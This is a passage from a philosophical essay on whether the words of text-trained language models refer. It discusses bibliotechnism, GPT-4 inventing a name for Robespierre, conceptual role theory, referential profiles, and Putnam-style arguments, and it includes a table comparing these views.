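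Someone who thinks text is enough could also say that training a model to predict text does favor internal states that track the world. People mostly write true things about France, so training strengthens states that carry information about the country. This would give a text-only model a standard of correctness, though an unreliable one where writers tend to be wrong.

### A library that makes up a name

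Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea, which they credit to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that language models are a cultural technology like libraries or printing presses. They call their version *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and its words can refer only *derivatively*, by depending on words that people wrote. For example, if a malfunctioning photocopier accidentally copies a page about Shakespeare, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

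A language model doesn't usually copy whole pages, so they start with a simpler machine that picks single words at random from human writing and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the order of the words is an accident. A slightly better machine takes a real sentence and swaps in another name. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because it keeps the structure of the original.

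They argue that modern models preserve something more general, which they call intelligibility. The models produce sensible text when trained on sensible text, and would very plausibly produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

This comparison is a rough test of whether the output depends on the intelligibility of the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the same test but keep the statistics of the text fixed. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same strings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that its output isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also fail this version of the test, since it would make the same marks whatever the words meant. They accept that photocopies are meaningful, so failing the test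 can't show that a model's words are meaningless.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this from the training text if nobody had called him that. (GPT-4 had trained on images and human feedback, so this isn't a test of text alone.)

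They consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and find problems with all four. To test the prompt writer's intentions, for example, they imagine a random generator producing the same request by chance, and judge that the new name would still refer to Robespierre.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name for him. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat new names as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, at least for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true.

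This evidence is fairly weak. Kripke's theory allows a description to introduce a name, and the words "Committee of Public Safety" already had a referent. "Marion Starlight" may therefore refer to whoever the description fits best, without the model having chosen anyone. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died on the same day as Robespierre. One could restart the conversation many times just after the description and ask who Marion is. If the model always answered Robespierre, that would suggest it had settled on him, while mixed answers would suggest it hadn't. Lederman and Mahowald also propose having a model draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, but they assume that models would succeed and didn't test it.

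### Meaning as a role, and reference as a profile

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid most of these problems in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). As Lederman and Mahowald summarise their view, meaning consists in how concepts relate to each other, so a model can use words meaningfully without encountering their referents. Philosophers call this kind of view *conceptual role* theory. It works best for words such as "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers both A and B from "A and B", arguably knows everything about what "and" means.

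Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, yet nobody thinks the circuit means "and". They think the pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it joins already express something true or false.

Conceptual roles explain how "Mordor" can be meaningful when there is no Mordor. For "France", the role would include having Paris as its capital, bordering Spain and using the euro, and evidence from probes and masked passages suggests that models learn a good deal of this. But the theory doesn't show that the word refers to France, because Putnam's rearrangements change the referents while keeping every role the same. A conceptual role theorist can accept this, since they hold that meaning doesn't need reference.

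Rhee, a physicist, tries to combine roles with inherited reference. He argues that reference depends on an organised set of abilities, which he calls a *referential profile*, and that it is misleading to picture reference as a link between one word and one thing. "Paris" brings the Louvre to mind in one conversation and the Olympics or a childhood holiday in another, but speakers still talk about the same city because they can identify it again, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, and correct each other's mistakes. People form their profiles partly through perception and memory. Their use of language leaves traces in text, and training turns those traces into numerical relations inside a model. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference.

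The proposal usefully connects the philosophy to things that researchers can measure, such as whether a model distinguishes the two cities called Paris. But Luke refers to Peano even though he has almost no profile of Peano and the little he has fits someone else. Profiles therefore explain identification better than they explain the minimum that reference requires.

### "France" from a machine that picks words at random

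The table compares what these views imply about the word "France" when Lederman and Mahowald's random word-copier produces it and when a text-only language model does.

| What reference requires | Random word-copier | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|
| A fitting description | No reference | Only if the words in its descriptions already refer |
| A word copied from text in which it refers | Refers | Refers |
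| Membership of a speech community | Probably no reference | May refer |
| An intention to use the name as others do | No reference | No reference, unless models have such intentions |
| States with the function of tracking France | No reference | Doubtful without human feedback |
| A person who uses the word to refer | No reference | No reference, though the text may be about France |
| A referential profile | No reference | May refer derivatively |

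Conceptual role theory isn't in the table because it makes meaning independent of reference.

If copying a word is enough to inherit its reference, the random machine's "France" refers to France. But the machine is just as likely to print the word after "tomato" as after "Paris is the capital of", and it contains no information about the country except how often people write its name. So the fact that a language model's words inherit their reference can't be evidence that the model has learned anything about France. Requiring the speaker to belong to a speech community doesn't change this much, because Luke belongs to one and has learned nothing true about Peano except that people call him "Peano".

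If reference required a referential profile or states that track France, it would imply some knowledge. But on those views, researchers would have to find out what the model had learned before they could conclude that its words refer.

Putnam's argument leads to the same conclusion without the word-copier. If the writers of a model's training text had used "Portugal" to mean Finland and changed the meanings of their other words to match, the model could still be exactly the same. According to the causal-historical theory, its "Portugal" would then refer to Finland. Since nothing inside the model would differ, it can't have learned the referent its word inherits.
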